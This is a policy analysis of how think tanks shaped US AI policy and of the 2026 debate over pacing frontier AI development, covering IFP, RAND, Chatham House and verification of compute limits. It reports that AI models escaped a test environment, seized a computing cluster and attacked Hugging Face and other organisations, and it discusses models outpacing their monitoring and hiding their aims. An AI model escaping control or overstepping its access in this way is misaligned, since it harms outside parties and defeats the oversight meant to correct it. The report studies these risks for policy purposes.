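80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy and strategy research* presents CSET as an example of what early preparation can achieve. CSET's researchers studied export controls when AI policy was a niche subject, and both their work and their founding director were ready when the government needed them. The guide adds that it is usually hard to know whether a piece of research changed a policy. 80,000 Hours has a stake in whether such research affects policy, since it advises people to take these jobs and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

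The export controls are the best case for the claim that expertise matters more inside government than in a report. Khan's brief was public for 21 months before the rules came out, but somebody in Washington still had to turn a general aim into technical limits and defend them against other departments. But the officials from CSET could draw on the brief's research, so the case does not show that having experts in government would have been enough without reports.

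The same case shows the danger of hiring from a narrow group, because Matheny hired from the institute he had founded. People who have worked together can act quickly because they share assumptions, but they are less likely to notice when an assumption is wrong. At GovAI, a few staff members choose about 100 people a year from nearly 20,000 applications, so their idea of a promising candidate can affect the whole field. GovAI says its Washington programme seeks people from across the political spectrum, which should help if the fellows also disagree about AI.

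Government relies on outside fellows mainly because it has too few technical staff, as both Horizon and its critics accept. Zwetsloot said he hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. If Congress paid for more permanent experts, it would depend less on any donor's choice of fellows.

GovAI could settle part of the argument by comparing the later careers of its fellows with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60 per cent of fellows and 50 per cent of the near-misses had AI governance jobs a year later, the fellowship would have raised that share by about ten percentage points. With 81 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 15 points, so the comparison would need several years of cohorts. Horizon's results are harder to interpret without a comparison group. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for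 donors, reports that everyone who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service, but says it is too early to judge the effect on their careers.

To measure influence on legislation, researchers could compare offices that hosted an AI fellow with offices that asked for one and did not get one. This is the fairest comparison because offices that host a fellow were probably interested in AI already. Researchers could check whether the two groups later introduced different bills, and whether the differences matched what the fellows had worked on. To test whether the advisers are too alike, they would need a public register of outside-funded staff and their donors, and an anonymous survey comparing the fellows' views on AI with those of other staff who work on it.

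## Advice on slowing frontier AI development in 2026

As of December 2026, American politicians are still divided over whether to slow the development of frontier AI. Supporters call the idea pacing, which can mean anything from a few weeks' delay before a training run to an international limit on how fast companies may improve their models. Think tanks have given officials different advice on pacing. Because the decision is still open, their recommendations are on record before anyone can claim credit for the result.

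### How pacing reached the agenda

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems taking over the research and engineering behind better AI systems. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, people may be unable to check the results in time. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP).

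The same month, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Several unreleased models had escaped from an isolated test environment, taken over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

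METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published independent investigations of the Hugging Face attack in August. Such investigations can show what the agents did and suggest why, but they do not establish whether Congress should slow development. The IFP report covers the attack in a few sentences, as one piece of evidence that companies struggle to control their models. Investigators also depend on what the company lets them see. Wiblin complained after the November elections that OpenAI had still not fully explained to the public how the agents took over its cluster.

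In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

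### How close AI research is to automation

The employees' letter claimed that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down was a good response. Fist and colleagues found the most evidence for the first claim. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23 per cent. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

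Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Automating more of the work may also not speed up progress, for example if good training data run short, or if models improve at mathematics but not at messier tasks whose answers are hard to check. In August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities, while Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had begun a steeper trend. Wiblin, citing a later METR report, thinks full automation may be possible as early as 2027.

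The evidence of danger is mostly theoretical. Fist and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- AI gives attackers new abilities before defenders can prepare.
- Models improve faster than a company's methods of monitoring and controlling them.
- One company keeps its best models to itself and gains a great deal of economic or political power.

They call these risks plausible but hard to evaluate. The summer's hacks support the second, because the models escaped control without research suddenly speeding up.

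CSET had reached a similar view before the incidents. In July 2025 it held a workshop on automated AI research, and Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) published the findings in *When AI Builds AI* the following January. The experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but CSET concluded that the possibility was serious enough to justify preparing at once. Saif Khan helped organise the workshop or draft its report and was also a lead author of the IFP report, so the two reports do not independently support each other.

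### IFP's case for preparing without slowing down

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP say they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", especially if governments regulate badly. Slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth. But they fear that an unprepared government would respond to a disaster with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centres.

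They therefore define pacing as a conditional rule. Government and industry would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move people and chips to safety research, defences against misuse, or serving customers. Suppose it was using 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for automated research and moved 40,000 of those 60,000 to these other uses. Its new models would improve more slowly, but no chips would stand idle and the public would get more use out of existing models.

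IFP wants any measure adopted now to meet five criteria:

1. It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little or brings clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

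The report's 23 recommendations cover seven areas:

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Congress makes developers disclose how they manage the risks of automated research |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, the federal AI testing centre |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI writes guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Verification | 6 | Government and industry build tools for checking how others use their chips |
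| Resilience | 2 | AI finds and fixes flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them |
| Lead over China | 7 | Stronger controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | The US and China write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities |

Only the guidelines deal directly with when to slow down, and IFP does not ask anyone to commit to them yet. This follows from the third criterion, which tends to exclude measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is real, such as a binding limit on automated research. The list offers officials sensible steps to take while they are unsure, but little help in deciding whether to slow down.

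The largest group of recommendations is about staying ahead of China. IFP says Chinese models have historically been around eight months behind the best American ones. If American companies worked at half speed for a year and Chinese companies did not slow down, the lead would shrink by six months, to two. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. Export controls could lengthen the lead, but they could also make China less willing to agree to joint limits. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) points out that Xi Jinping has accused the United States and its allies of trying to contain and encircle China.

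Several of these measures are older than the pacing debate, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. IFP had already asked for the $84 million, and Khan had argued for controls on chipmaking equipment since his time at CSET. The employees' letter was therefore not the original reason for these proposals, though their age doesn't make them wrong.

### RAND on surviving the transition

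RAND's researchers have concentrated on avoiding a disaster however fast AI develops. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* in April, before the summer's incidents became public. They argue that an all-out race is dangerous if each country believes the first to build AGI will dominate permanently. A government that thinks it is about to lose may misread its rival's actions or take desperate risks.

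The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could destroy its nuclear weapons, so its leaders might have had to act very quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, enough weapons would have survived a first strike that leaders could wait. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to gain similar room for error by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces.

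They say that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress. In September, Mueller told RAND's podcast that government has limited ability to influence how the technology advances, and compared the situation to shooting rapids. That claim probably understates Washington's influence at home, where a few companies do most of the frontier training and several of their leaders have said they would support managing the pace. It is more convincing for the world as a whole, because the United States cannot set China's pace.

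Other RAND papers make related arguments. In March, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argued that experts disagree so strongly about AI's future that policy should aim mainly at the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presented resilience and risk management as core parts of competing successfully. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) set out six possible national strategies and several "no-regret" first steps, much as IFP later did. In September RAND published a strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* presents it as addressing how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage despite deep uncertainty.

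Resilience is useful however fast AI develops, but it takes time to build. A hospital can't replace insecure software overnight, and manufacturing a new vaccine requires a factory. Slowing development would give defenders longer to prepare. IFP argues that better defences would also raise the level of danger at which a slowdown becomes necessary.

RAND has also examined whether countries could stop each other by force. Under a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each country would deter the others from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious level of AI progress that should trigger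 an attack, and no intelligence reliable enough to justify one. A voluntary agreement would also need a clear threshold and good information, but a mistake under one would be less likely to start a war.

### Calls for stronger action

Wiblin goes beyond preparation and argues that companies should slow down while their models are at around human level, so that they have time to test the models' behaviour, check the work the models do and improve alignment techniques. Without that time, he thinks companies will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that hide their true aims. Much of his disagreement with IFP is about how much evidence a government should wait for. IFP would slow development only after a company crossed a defined threshold, while Wiblin thinks the danger is close enough to justify acting sooner.

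Amodei's five principles for legislation also go much further than IFP's recommendations. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei also wants limits on recursive self-improvement and measures to control the overall pace of development. The power to block training resembles the licences that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023, and is open to the same objection, that it would favour large companies.

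In an August report, IFP recommended placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies, which resembles Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the report's 23 recommendations in his newsletter that month (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*), so at least one senior person at Anthropic had read it. This does not show that Amodei took the idea from the report.

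Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, advised the UK government in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) to help coordinate countries that lack the resources of the US or China. Twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, had just called for measures to control frontier models, and Britain had not signed.

Advocacy groups have made simpler demands. Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development and has begun a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director argues that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. But a halt in the United States alone would use up the lead over China that IFP wants to extend, and an international halt would need a way to detect violations.

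### How outsiders could verify a limit

The US government could probably enforce a limit on American companies with ordinary legal penalties. An international limit is harder because each country needs to know that the others are keeping to it. IFP says that, with today's technology, governments would probably have to rely on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It warns that without better tools, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing.

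Inspectors would first have to find every large data centre, because a country could obey the limit at its declared sites and break it at a secret one. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden sites with satellite images and infrared sensors, and compare the number of chips a country has acquired with the number it has declared. Location checks on exported chips would also help. Inspectors would then need to learn what the chips were doing without seeing trade secrets. IFP describes four methods:

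| Method | How it would work | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices in the data centre record signals such as power use, which indicate the type of work | An operator might disguise one type of work as another |
| Mechanisms in chips | Secure hardware confirms claims about how a chip has been used | The owner has physical access to the chip and may tamper with it |
| Spot checks | An automatic system reruns a small sample of the work and compares the results | Work missing from the record escapes the check |
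| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system examines secret information, reports whether the operator broke the agreement, then wipes its memory | Both sides must trust the same system |

Spot checks show how a small sample can reveal cheating. Suppose that one computing job in 100 breaks the limit and inspectors rerun 300 jobs chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

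If only one job in 1,000 breaks the limit, the chance of finding a violation falls to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to rerun about 3,000 jobs to bring it back to 95 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the operator records every job before learning which ones the inspectors will choose.

None of these methods is mature, and even on optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on them. A single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million. IFP therefore proposes shared test facilities and a contest in which teams run small computing clusters under mock agreements. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. IFP also cites a precedent for government research, Project Vela, which developed ways to check that the Soviet Union was obeying the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

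Even with better hardware, IFP's own version of pacing would be hard to verify. A power meter might show whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but it could hardly distinguish research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, since both involve training models and running experiments, and some experiments do both. An AI inspector, or an evaluator working inside the company, would have a better chance of telling them apart. American companies might accept such evaluators, but the United States and China seem much less likely to admit each other's.

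### What governments had done by December

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and leaves room for future regulation, but mostly relies on steps such as internal and external safety audits. These steps deal with how companies check their models more than how fast they develop them. Think tanks had recommended outside audits, but so had several companies and legislators, so the accord is weak evidence that any particular institute influenced the White House.

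The administration has shown little sign of adopting IFP's most concrete request, which is for $84 million in funding. CAISI's successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much, close to the amount IFP wants.

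The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). IFP had suggested that the two countries use their dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. Sharing testing practices is a small step towards the guidelines, but Bessent's list included neither verification nor a limit on development.

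RAND's 2025 paper on American and Chinese incentives is a closer match. It argued that both countries had reason to cooperate against AI systems acting on their own and against non-experts using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. It also suggested building on their November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends the earlier principle much as RAND had suggested, but diplomats could easily have thought of this step themselves. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.

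Britain's goal is more ambitious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. He has named four guardrails: human control, transparency, independent oversight and keeping the technology away from "bad actors". Chatham House's advice about British leadership fits this plan, but Burnham had already promised to lead work on a global agreement when the institute published it. In July, Chatham House had also published a call for international principles by the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). Similar wording in British policy and Chatham House publications may therefore have come from the government.

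Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Audits could delay a model's release without slowing the company's internal research.

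The bipartisan FRONTIER Act deals more directly with that research. It would make developers explain publicly how they review risks before using a model internally, report confidentially to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. IFP supports these disclosure rules, but its report came out after the bill's introduction in July. Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

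CSET's Owen Daniels told AP that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. The framework covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI, none of which concerns the speed of frontier development. Following it could make a veto less likely, but Daniels said it would be difficult to satisfy the White House while convincing voters that a bill addressed all their concerns. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

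Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override his veto. He urges specialists to draft legislation before then. But he expects many of the legislators involved to know little about AI and to need a simple message for the public, such as "ban superintelligence". IFP's conditional thresholds would be much harder to explain, even if its researchers had worked out every detail beforehand.
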